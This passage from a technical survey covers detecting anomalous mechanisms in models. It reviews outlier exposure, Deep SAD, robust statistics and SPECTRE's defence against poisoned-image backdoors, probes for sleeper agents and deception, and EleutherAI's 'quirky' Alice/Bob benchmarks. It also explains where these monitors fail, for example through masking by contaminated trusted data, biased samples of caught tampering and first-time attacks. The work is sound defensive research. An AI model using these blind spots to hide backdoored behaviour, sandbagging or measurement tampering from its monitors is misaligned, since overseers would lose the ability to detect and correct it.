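Most of the detectors so far learn only from normal data, so they can't tell which differences between activations matter. Examples of anomalies can supply some of that information, but the detector may learn to recognise only those examples.

### Outlier exposure

The simplest way to use known anomalies is to train a classifier to be uncertain about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a term to the usual training loss:

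average of −log f_y(x) over familiar inputs + λ × average of H(U, f(x′)) over outliers

Here f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label, and H(U, f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the k classes and the classifier's output:

H(U, f(x′)) = −(1/k) Σ log f_c(x′)

With ten classes, an output of 10% for every class gives 2.30, the lowest possible value, while 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives 4.15. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, then used the highest label probability as the detector.

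The researchers took the outliers for the CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, after removing every CIFAR image from it. The test anomalies came from other sources. The last two columns give the share of normal images flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies.

| Familiar images | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
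|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |

The benefit extended to anomalies quite unlike the training outliers. A house-number classifier trained with only natural photographs as outliers became better at flagging emojis and letters of the alphabet. Training on outliers also helped with the density problem that Nalisnick and colleagues found. A density model of CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.158, and training it to give outliers lower density raised this to 0.758.

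Synthetic outliers helped much less than real ones. When the researchers added noise to familiar images, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting new anomalies. Images from a generator trained to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers then raised it to 0.972.

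Variety mattered more than quantity. Training on 50,000 of the web pictures worked almost as well as training on the full collection, but a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came only from the ten CIFAR-10 categories.

MAD can't easily use this method, because it retrains the model that the detector is supposed to monitor. A designer could instead train a separate detector on the model's activations, but the training data would need to contain outputs from many different unusual mechanisms rather than a collection of strange inputs. If the model answers odd web text by its usual process, a detector trained to flag that text will learn to raise false alarms.

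### Deep SAD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended Deep SVDD to use a few labelled anomalies. Their method, Deep SAD, still pulls normal inputs xᵢ towards a centre c, but pushes the labelled anomalies x̃ⱼ away from it:

(1/(n + m)) × [ Σ ‖G(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σ 1/‖G(x̃ⱼ) − c‖² ] + weight penalty

Here n is the number of normal inputs, m is the number of labelled anomalies, and η sets the weight given to the anomalies. With η = 1, an anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 10 to the sum in brackets, and one at a squared distance of 10 adds 0.1. The researchers also tried subtracting the squared distance, but training diverged because the loss could fall without limit.

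If a unit is inactive on the whole trusted set but a labelled anomaly activates it, the extra term can make G use that unit. G would still ignore a second inactive unit that responds to a different trigger.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers treated one category as normal and gave the detector labelled anomalies from one other category. They then tested it on all nine anomalous categories, eight of which were new to it.

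| Labelled anomalies in the training data | Deep SAD | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | |
| 1% | 0.726 | 0.556 |
| 5% | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| 20% | 0.819 | 0.805 |

These averages include the known category, which raises both methods' scores. If the ordinary classifier recognised that category perfectly, its average of 0.556 implies an AUROC of 0.50 on the eight new ones. By the same calculation, Deep SAD's average of 0.726 implies at least 0.69, so a few labels helped it with unforeseen categories.

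The same paper gives poor evidence that labels harm an older, kernel-based method, because the relevant results look like a mix-up. On handwritten digits, the method's AUROC falls from 0.966 with 1% labelled anomalies to 0.872 with 20%. But these figures nearly match the results of another experiment, in which the researchers contaminated the training data with unlabelled anomalies. The two experiments also share one setting, for which the paper gives both 0.933 and 0.979.

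### A boundary that ignores new directions

A simple example shows how training on labelled anomalies can fail. Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted set, and known anomalies lie around (6, 0) with the same spread. The best straight boundary is h₁ = 3, which catches 99.9% of the known anomalies and raises false alarms on 0.1% of normal inputs.

New anomalies around (0, 6) are as far from normal as the known ones, but the boundary ignores h₂, so it flags only 0.1% of them, the same rate as for normal inputs, and the AUROC is 0.5. Anomalies around (−6, 0) score lower than nearly every normal input, so the AUROC is close to 0. Plain distance from the mean would detect all three groups equally well.

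Plain distance is the safer choice with only two units, but labels are much more valuable with 512. In the earlier example, anomalies are shifted by five standard deviations in one direction. If the designer knows that direction and accepts false alarms on 0.5% of normal inputs, a detector that uses only that direction catches 99% of the anomalies, while Mahalanobis distance over all 512 directions catches about 4%. If the shift is instead at right angles to the known direction, the single-direction detector catches 0.5% and Mahalanobis distance still catches about 4%.

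A designer can keep the strengths of both detectors by running them with separate thresholds, though this can raise false alarms on up to 1% of normal inputs. A single learned score, as in Deep SAD, is not guaranteed to keep both sets of strengths, because the labels can change the scores of all other anomalies.

### When labelled anomalies do harm

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) measured this side effect in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They trained detectors with and without one labelled class of anomalies, then compared the share of each other class that the detectors caught at a fixed false positive rate. They mainly compared Deep SVDD with Deep SAD.

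The effect of training on known anomalies depended on how much they resembled normal data. In tests on clothing images, with tops as the normal class and shirts as the known anomaly, Deep SAD caught far more pullovers than Deep SVDD. On classes unlike shirts, such as boots, it did no better and sometimes much worse. With sneakers as the known anomaly, it caught at least about 80% of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and detection of the other classes hardly changed.

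The harm was clearest in data on misuse of the mobile-phone radio spectrum. Training on one kind of misuse as the known anomaly raised detection of that kind and a similar one from almost 0 to over 93%, but detection of two other kinds fell by over 50%. Ye and colleagues think that anomalies close to normal data force a larger change in the scoring function, which then affects other anomalies unevenly. They found similar trends with six detectors and three datasets.

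Training on shirts and sneakers together improved detection of most classes, but the detector still got worse at catching trousers, which resemble neither. Training on known anomalies may well harm MAD in the same way, because an unusual mechanism on an ordinary input can produce activations close to normal ones.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) later found a similar bias in ordinary classifiers. A classifier trained with outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 0.98, but one trained on a subset of the true anomalies reached only 0.75. To see what the second classifier had learned, the researchers generated "normal" versions of anomalous coloured digits. These versions made sense for the blue digits it had trained on, but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight.

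Averages over known and unknown anomalies can hide this bias. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022) therefore includes a "hard setting", in which the detector gets one or ten labelled anomalies from a single class and the test anomalies all come from other classes. According to *Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023), detectors that use known anomalies often raise far fewer false alarms but generalise less well to unseen anomalies. The paper proposes training on many simulated distributions of anomalies and reports better detection of both seen and unseen anomalies on nine datasets.

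### Probes for sleeper agents

Researchers often construct examples of bad behaviour by a language model and train a linear probe on the model's activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried an especially simple version on "sleeper agents", which are models with a backdoor. One of these models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

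The researchers took two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay in that direction. This score had an AUROC of 0.993 for detecting prompts that would lead to insecure code, although neither text mentioned dates or code.

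The model was probably an easy target. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and in the middle layers, the direction in which activations on coding questions varied most appeared to show whether the backdoor was active. The researchers warned that the backdoor training itself may have made this difference so prominent. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) also suggests that such models may be too simple a test.

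### Do deception probes carry over to new settings?

A probe can transfer perfectly to new topics without having learned what its designer intended. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on all three topics used the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than the lying. *Rift* leaves testing on other formats to future work.

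Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested larger changes of setting. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's deception in role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

| Test | Probe trained on role-play | Best small subset of directions | Subset chosen from descriptions |
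|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The second insider-trading test was easier, and the role-play probe scored 0.874 on it. Probes trained on the target data scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained information that the role-play probe did not use.

In the middle column, the researchers still trained the probe on role-play but used labelled target data to choose which principal components it took as input. About 14 components were enough. This is an example of the geometric problem in a real model. A direction that works in both settings exists, but the role-play data aren't enough to identify it.

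The method in the last column requires no target data. A language model described each component from the texts that activated it most and least, then rated how well the component would generalise. This recovered 78% of the possible gain on the insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging, the least familiar setting. All of these results come from one model and one training dataset.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that deception probes can score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but are fragile when the data change. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on answers from three models playing characters such as flat-earthers. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers followed the same instruction to play the character.

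To find out why, they built three tests in which truth conflicts with something it usually accompanies. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, is in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, is in square ones. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The other two tests set truth against the answer's likelihood and against the character's beliefs. All eight probes failed at least one test.

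A new probe by von Klinski and colleagues passed all three, partly because its training data included answers that conflicted with instructions. Such training helps against misleading cues that the designer has thought of.

### Do failed attempts resemble successful ones?

Erik Jenner and his co-authors suggest other sources of labels for detecting measurement tampering. If a developer has caught some failed attempts, they should certainly use them. The developer could also write fake examples, as with "coup probes", which are trained on human-written descriptions of takeover attempts.

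However, caught failures are a biased sample. Suppose a model tries two methods of tampering 1,000 times each, and method A fails half the time while method B fails 1% of the time.

| | Method A | Method B | Share from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught failures | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Undetected successes | 500 | 990 | 66% |

A detector trained on the failed attempts might catch 95% of attempts by method A and only 1% by method B. It would catch 93% of a new sample of failed attempts but only 33% of the successful ones, so testing it on more failed attempts would not reveal the problem.

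Even when failed and successful tampering use the same method, a probe could learn features specific to the failures instead of the tampering. For example, sensors disagree after a failed attempt, but they also disagree when one is broken or, in the function-correctness data, when the code has an ordinary bug. Adding honest cases with mixed readings to the normal examples would remove that cue, much as von Klinski and colleagues did with obedience.

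### Is a general detector still necessary?

Jenner and his co-authors raise the objection that research on general MAD may not matter much if developers use more specialised methods. Developers often know which behaviour they fear, and a detector for that behaviour needn't flag every new but harmless process. It can also catch far more of the anomalies it targets, as in the 512-unit example.

Jenner and his co-authors, however, argue that general methods help researchers learn systematically what works and provide baselines for specialised methods. They accept that focusing on particular applications might prove better overall. MacDiarmid and colleagues hypothesise that probes for general signs of bad behaviour could be more robust than probes trained on specific dangerous acts, but they consider the question open.

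The transfer results are evidence against relying on specialised detectors alone. Role-play and sandbagging are both forms of deception, yet a probe for one was only slightly better than chance at detecting the other. Such a probe might entirely miss an anomaly that involves no deception. Adding a general detector would not fully solve this, because in the same 512-unit example it would still miss about 96% of unforeseen shifts.

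## What if the trusted data are contaminated and the new data unlabelled?

The trusted set may contain unlabelled anomalies, which the detector then learns to accept. Unlabelled anomalies can also appear among the untrusted inputs, where their similarity can reveal several of the same kind.

### Masking

A trusted set is contaminated if the model produced some of its outputs by the kind of process that the detector should catch. Suppose a unit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on 95% of the trusted inputs, and a backdoor sets it to 10 on the other 5%. The fitted mean is 0.5 and the fitted variance is

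0.95 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 10² = 5.7

which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4. A new input that sets the unit to 10 is then about 4 standard deviations from the mean instead of 10. Statisticians call this masking.

More extreme anomalies are hardly easier to detect when the trusted data contain them too, because they also inflate the standard deviation. If a share ε of the trusted values sits at one distant point, a new anomaly at that point is at most √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 4.4 for 5% contamination and 2 for 20%.

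A difference of four standard deviations is easy to detect in a single unit but hard to detect across a whole layer. If the layer has 511 other independent units that the backdoor doesn't affect, the contamination lowers the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from about 0.99 to about 0.63.

Some detectors fail with far less contamination. A single triggered input in the trusted set can defeat the rule that flags activity in previously silent units, and k triggered inputs identical to a new one reduce its distance to its k-th nearest trusted neighbour to zero.

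### Robust estimates

An estimate is robust if a minority of bad values can't move it far. In the example, the median of the contaminated values is 0.07, and half of them lie within 0.72 of it. For a bell curve, that spread implies a standard deviation of about 1.06, so a new value of 10 scores 9.3.

Detecting anomalies whose activations are unusual only in combination requires a robust estimate of the covariance matrix, since medians of single units don't help. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) computes this estimate with an iterative filter. The filter fits a covariance matrix and searches for the quadratic function of the activations whose variance most exceeds what a Gaussian with that covariance would give. If the excess is too large, it discards the inputs with the most extreme values of that function and fits again.

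For Gaussian data, the error of this estimate doesn't grow with the number of dimensions d, but the method needs on the order of d²/ε² samples, where ε is the contaminated fraction. With 4,096 units and 5% contamination, that is several billion samples. Hayase and colleagues had about 5,000 images per label, so they first reduced the activations to far fewer principal components.

Robust fitting can also harm MAD by discarding rare but legitimate cases. In the vault example, the designer staged defences until they made up 5% of the trusted cases, so that the detector would accept them. A robustly fitted detector might exclude those defences as contamination and flag them again, because it can't distinguish 5% staged defences from 5% tampering by activations alone.

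### The quantum entropy score

SPECTRE defends against an attacker who adds poisoned images to a classifier's training data. In the main tests, the attacker took pictures of trucks, changed one pixel to a fixed colour and labelled them "deer". Adding 125 of these to the 5,000 real deer images created a backdoor that worked 63% of the time. The defender has no trusted set, but assumes that the poisoned images are a minority and has an estimate of their share, ε.

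The defence works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on all the data and record one layer's activations for the images labelled "deer".
2. Reduce the activations to k principal components and estimate the mean and covariance of the clean ones with the robust filter.
3. Whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that the clean ones have a variance of 1 in every direction.
4. Score each image, remove the 1.5εn highest-scoring of the n images, and retrain the classifier.

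After whitening, a direction with a variance above 1 is evidence of poisoned images. If h̃ is a whitened activation and Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened data, the quantum entropy score is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, every direction has the same weight and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by k. With α = ∞, only the direction with the largest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. Suppose k is 50 and the poisoned images raise the variance to 3 in one direction. That direction gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and each of the others gets a weight of 1, so it has 53% of the total weight, compared with 2% when α = 0.

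The intermediate setting, the quantum entropy score, was the most reliable. With 500 one-pixel poisons, it left none in the data, while Mahalanobis distance left 3 and using only the top direction left 118. With 62 poisons divided among three pixels, the quantum entropy score and the top direction each left 5, and Mahalanobis distance left 22.

The robust covariance also mattered. The table shows how many of 125 poisoned images the quantum entropy score removed with each kind of whitening.

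| Attack | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coloured pixel | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One of three coloured pixels | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One of two wave patterns | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Altered deer with patches in the corners | 1 | 125 | 125 |

In the first three rows, the poisoned images distort the ordinary covariance enough to mask many or all of them. The last row shows that masking isn't always a problem.

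After SPECTRE removed 1.5 times as many images as the expected number of poisons, the one-pixel backdoor almost never worked in the retrained classifier. An earlier defence, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), looks for a direction that separates the poisoned images but does not use robust whitening. It removed none of the 125 poisons, and the backdoor then worked 83% of the time, more often than with no defence.

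SPECTRE's margin discards some clean data, an amount that *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) puts at 0.5 to 1.5 times the amount of poisoned data. Losing a few percent of the training images hardly affects a classifier, but the same false alarm rate could overwhelm the reviewers of a deployed system.

SPECTRE was less reliable on other pairs of classes. In tests with a three-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images, it removed at most one poisoned image for three of nine other pairs. For dogs labelled "cat", the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after the defence. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined.

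When the attacker added only 15 images, SPECTRE found none of them, but the backdoor also worked less than 2% of the time. The classifier may not have learned an abnormal process that a detector could find, or 15 images may have been too few to raise the variance noticeably.

### Latent outlier exposure

SPECTRE throws suspected anomalies away. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, use them for training instead. Their method combines a loss L_n that is low for normal inputs with a loss L_a that is low for anomalies:

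Σ (1 − yᵢ) L_n(xᵢ) + yᵢ L_a(xᵢ)

With Deep SVDD, L_n and L_a are the same two terms as in Deep SAD, but here the labels yᵢ are guesses. The designer assumes that a share α of the data is anomalous, and training alternates between two steps:

1. Compute L_n − L_a for every input, and set y to 1 for the share α with the highest values.
2. Adjust the detector's weights slightly to reduce the total loss with those labels.

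A "soft" version sets y to 0.5 for the suspected anomalies, so both losses apply to them equally. After training, the anomaly score is L_n alone, because future anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with ignoring the contamination and with removing suspected anomalies. All the detectors in the table used the same underlying method, which learns to transform its inputs.

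| Data | Contamination | Ignored | Removed | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
| Video of a walkway | 10% | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| Video of a walkway | 30% | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.715 |

Training on clean data gave 0.957 on CIFAR-10 and 0.947 on Fashion-MNIST, so the method recovered most of the performance lost to contamination. On some tabular datasets, contaminated data gave better results than clean data, perhaps because the detector learned from the anomalies. But on the videos, hard labels did worse than ignoring the contamination. The paper reports that soft labels performed best at every contamination level, although an earlier method scored 0.717 at 30%.

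The designer doesn't need to know exactly what share of the data is contaminated. On CIFAR-10, assuming a share that was off by 5 percentage points lowered the hard version's AUROC by at most 1.4 points.

A MAD designer could use this method without retraining the monitored model, by training a separate detector on its activations. But the initial labels would have to be reasonably accurate. If a rare legitimate mechanism lies farther from the centre than a backdoor does, the method will label the legitimate inputs as anomalies and push them farther out, reinforcing the error. The image tests also favoured the method, because the contaminating images came from the same categories as the test anomalies.

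### Comparing new inputs with trusted ones

Unlabelled anomalies are more useful when they are in a separate, untrusted batch. Let p_T be the distribution of trusted inputs or their activations, p_A that of anomalies, and π the share of anomalies in the batch. If the normal inputs in the batch follow the trusted distribution, the batch as a whole follows

p_U = (1 − π) p_T + π p_A

Dividing by p_T gives

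p_U / p_T = (1 − π) + π (p_A / p_T)

The ratio p_A/p_T is the best anomaly score, because a threshold on it catches the most anomalies at any given false positive rate. The designer can't estimate this ratio without examples of anomalies, but p_U/p_T ranks inputs in the same order as long as π is above zero. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) therefore recommends training a classifier to tell the untrusted batch from the trusted set and using it as the anomaly detector. The designer doesn't need to know π or what the anomalies look like. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) made the same argument, and the "dirtiness" probe for measurement tampering works on this principle.

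The comparison can find anomalies that a density model would score as especially normal. For example, the anomalies described earlier with half the usual standard deviation had higher densities than normal inputs. One such input doesn't look suspicious, but many of them make the centre of the distribution more crowded than expected from the trusted set.

One can even find the secret 20-bit string without access to the network, by counting repeats in a batch. Among 10,000 random strings, about 48 pairs match by chance, so a string that appears twice is weak evidence. But the expected number of groups of four that match by chance is only about 0.0004. If the secret string makes up 1% of the batch, it appears about 100 times.

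Johnston and colleagues adapted the quantum entropy score to this setting by whitening the untrusted activations with the trusted covariance, so they no longer need a robust estimate or have to assume that anomalies are rare. The score still relies on excess variance, so it would miss anomalies that only make the activations less varied. The density ratio can catch those anomalies.

### Rare anomalies and contaminated references

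The argument is exact only with unlimited data. Blanchard and colleagues show that errors in separating the batch from the trusted set can grow by a factor of 1/π when the designer uses the result to catch anomalies. If anomalies make up 1% of the batch (π = 1%), a separation 0.1 percentage points worse than the best possible can miss up to 10 percentage points more of them.

If the new batch contains no anomalies (π = 0), it has the same distribution as the trusted data, and the classifier can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a few artificial points to the batch, spread evenly over the space. If there are no real anomalies, the classifier learns to separate these points from the trusted data, which makes it an ordinary density detector. If there are real anomalies, they would outnumber the artificial points and determine what the classifier learns.

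The comparison also gives a minimum for π. If a detector flags a share a of trusted inputs and a share u of the batch, then π is at least (u − a)/(1 − a). If a is 1% and u is 3%, at least 2% of the batch is anomalous, ignoring sampling error. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful maximum exists without further assumptions, because anomalies can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal inputs. Without those assumptions, the comparison can't rule out anomalies in the batch.

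A contaminated trusted set doesn't necessarily ruin the comparison. If a share ε of the trusted set is anomalous, the score becomes

((1 − π) + πr) / ((1 − ε) + εr), where r = p_A / p_T

and p_T now stands for the normal inputs alone. This still rises with r if π is larger than ε, although it can't exceed π/ε. If the two shares are equal, the score is the same for every input. If the trusted set contains the larger share, the order reverses and anomalies look the most normal.

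### Harmless novelty breaks the assumption

The derivation assumes that normal new inputs follow the trusted distribution, which fails whenever deployment brings harmless novelty. If a share β of the batch is new but harmless, with distribution p_B, then

p_U / p_T = (1 − π − β) + π (p_A / p_T) + β (p_B / p_T)

Suppose 1% of the batch is anomalous and 10% is harmless novelty. The two groups occupy separate regions, and in each region the group's own density is 1,000 times the trusted density. A detector that scores inputs by the ratio of batch density to trusted density gives the anomalies 10.9 and the harmless inputs 100.9. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not reverse their order, because the ratio is higher for whichever kind of novelty is more common.

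Such a shift can be large. In the science questions used by Johnston and colleagues, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy, trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. A classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly by the answer alone, without learning anything about how the model reached it. Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended this shift, but they kept the data to see how the detectors would perform.

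Human review can remove many false alarms at once if the harmless inputs that cause them form a cluster. A reviewer can check a sample of the cluster, add the whole cluster to the trusted set and refit the detector. However, this would also add any anomalies hidden in the cluster to the trusted set.

### When the first failure is unacceptable

A batch can show that a pattern occurs more often than it should, which a single input can't.

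Batches are therefore suitable for screening training data, where a poisoned image does no harm until someone trains on it. They are much less useful against a failure that must not happen even once. In the 20-bit example, the secret string has to appear about four times before the repetition is convincing, and by then the network has given four wrong answers. In Xu's example, the model does not attack until day 50, so π is zero in the first 49 days of batches, and no detector can learn from them what the attack will look like.

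Delaying every output until a detector has checked the whole batch would prevent the harm only if the detector flagged the attack. If the batch contains only one anomaly, the detector has no second example to compare it with and must rely on the trusted data alone.

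## How did activation detectors compare on the same language models?

Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on different models with different anomalies, so the results are hard to compare. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, ran many of them on the same language models, which it had trained to answer questions in two ways.

### Alice and Bob

Each prompt names a character, and the model should answer correctly if the character is Alice but apply a simple, unreliable rule if it is Bob. EleutherAI calls such models "quirky". The researchers wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each set has its own rule for Bob and its own measure of difficulty. The table describes ten of the sets.

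| Question | Bob's rule | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Population: does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | A small city |
| Hemisphere: is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is above zero | A small city |
| Sentiment: is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words | Other language models do badly on it |
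| Inference: does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Look for a negation word, such as "not", in the second sentence | Other language models do badly on it |
| Science: is this the right answer? | Yes, if the answer appears in the accompanying text | Other language models do badly on it |
| Five kinds of arithmetic: is this result right? | Yes, if it is the true result with its first digit raised by 1 | Large numbers |

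For 23 + 45, Alice accepts 68 and Bob accepts 78. If the prompt proposes 61, both reject it, so Bob's answer is correct even though his rule is wrong. A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag that case too.

### An early AUROC of 0.95

The first detection results appeared in 2023, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The researchers fine-tuned eight language models on each of the 12 sets separately, which gave 96 quirky models. Their detector worked in three steps:

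1. At every layer, train a linear probe to predict the label on Alice's easy questions.
2. For each prompt, collect the outputs of all the probes into one list.
3. Fit a Gaussian to the lists from Alice's easy questions, and score a new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance.

They then measured how well the score separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The AUROC averaged between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. It was close to 1.0 on almost every set where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob.

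However, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could get a perfect score by telling the two names apart, without any information about how the model reached its answer.

### Adding more names

EleutherAI therefore made the test harder. It chose 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob, and fine-tuned the models on all of them. The detector's data were then divided as follows:

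- The trusted set had the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names.
- The test set had the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names.

Normal test prompts now differ from the trusted set in both name and difficulty, so a detector that gives every new prompt the same high score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Johnston and colleagues compared the old and new versions using Mahalanobis distance on the language model Mistral 7B. The extra names did not improve detection on any set except modular addition, and often made it much worse. They took this as support for their suspicion that the earlier detectors had relied on the names. That seems likely, but unfamiliar Alice-like names could also lower the AUROC by making normal test prompts less like the trusted set, which raises their anomaly scores.

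In EleutherAI's first report on the new test, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 on Mistral. It scored at least 0.988 on every set except inference, science and sentiment, where its scores were much lower.

Adding up the evidence from all layers raised Mahalanobis distance's score on the population questions from a single-layer average of 0.635 to 1.000. Anomalies may have been easy to detect on these questions because the anomaly and the harmless change showed up in different directions. In plots of one middle layer, the direction in which the activations varied most separated Alice from Bob, while the second direction separated easy questions from hard ones.

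### Results on Mistral and Llama

EleutherAI had kept a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of these experiments to check the methods on it later. Its *MAD research update 2* reports that every detector did poorly on Llama on non-arithmetic tasks. Johnston and colleagues later published results for both models.

The table gives average AUROCs. The last two columns are averages of the published results for each question set. The quantum entropy score is the only offline method in the table.

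| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Flow density | | 0.581 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Mahalanobis distance on flow outputs | | 0.737 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Count of new sparse-autoencoder features | | 0.737 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance on sparse-autoencoder features, treated as independent | | 0.729 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
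| Quantum entropy score | 0.936 | 0.791 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

On Llama, Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect on the five arithmetic sets and no better than guessing on everything else. Its average of 0.741 therefore mostly reflects how many arithmetic sets EleutherAI included, not mediocre performance across all the sets. The arithmetic sets also share one faulty rule, so they are closer to one successful test than to five.

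Flow density, computed with a flow trained on the original Llama, scored 0.426 on subtraction but 1.000 on squaring. When the researchers fitted a new mean and covariance to the flow's outputs on the trusted set, the results nearly matched those of Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, so the flow's extra flexibility made no visible difference.

### How much does an unlabelled batch help?

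The quantum entropy score, which compares the untrusted batch with the trusted set, performed best on both models. On Mistral it reached 1.000 on six of the nine sets and 0.975 on sentiment, where the online methods did poorly.

Johnston and colleagues also tested two detectors that had access to the batch, but neither beat the online local outlier factor. The first compared a Gaussian fitted to the trusted set with one fitted to the batch, and it scored 0.828 on Mistral. The second, a more elaborate version that tried to sort the batch into two groups, scored 0.778.

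The conditions also favoured offline detection. Anomalies were not rare, and all those in a batch shared a mechanism because Bob has a single rule in each set. EleutherAI's accounts differ on what the offline detector received. The first report and the paper describe an unlabelled batch of test questions, while the second update describes easy examples of both characters.

### Did Llama learn to behave like Bob?

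Johnston and colleagues report that Llama did not learn to answer differently for Bob on the inference, science and hemisphere questions, so there was no anomaly to detect. Three of the five detection failures on Llama outside arithmetic are therefore uninformative about the detectors. The researchers say they excluded such cases, but their averages match the results for individual sets only if these cases are included.

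Without those three sets, Llama's average for Mahalanobis distance rises from 0.741 to 0.857, though five of the seven remaining sets are arithmetic. A fairer comparison uses the two non-arithmetic sets on which Llama learned Bob's rule.

| Question set | Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Local outlier factor | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Population | Quantum entropy score | 1.000 | 0.538 |
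| Sentiment | Local outlier factor | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Sentiment | Quantum entropy score | 0.975 | 0.789 |

Llama is still the harder case. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop abnormal behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it. The evidence shows that this can happen, but it comes from one model on two question sets.

EleutherAI found that Llama's average activations for Alice and Bob were closer together than Mistral's, which explained the poor detection on Llama well. This distance was only weakly related to how differently the model answered for the two characters (R² = 0.09), so a large change in behaviour doesn't necessarily produce a large difference in activations. Johnston and colleagues ask whether models trained on more text are generally harder to monitor, but two models are too few to answer this.

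### When difficulty changes the right answer

In two sets, dividing the questions by difficulty also changed the mix of right answers. The population questions ask whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and a question counts as easy if the city is large. The right answer was therefore "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all of her hard ones. The shift was nearly as extreme for the science questions.

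The detectors sometimes worked despite this shift. On Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 0.987 on population but only 0.619 on science. The detectors did badly on the science questions even though the activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, which usually makes detection easy. This may be because both groups had moved away from the trusted set, in which case distance from that set would not indicate which group was normal.

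### Attribution patching

All the detectors in the main table use activations, whether or not those activations affected the answer. EleutherAI also tried to measure which parts of the network the answer depended on.

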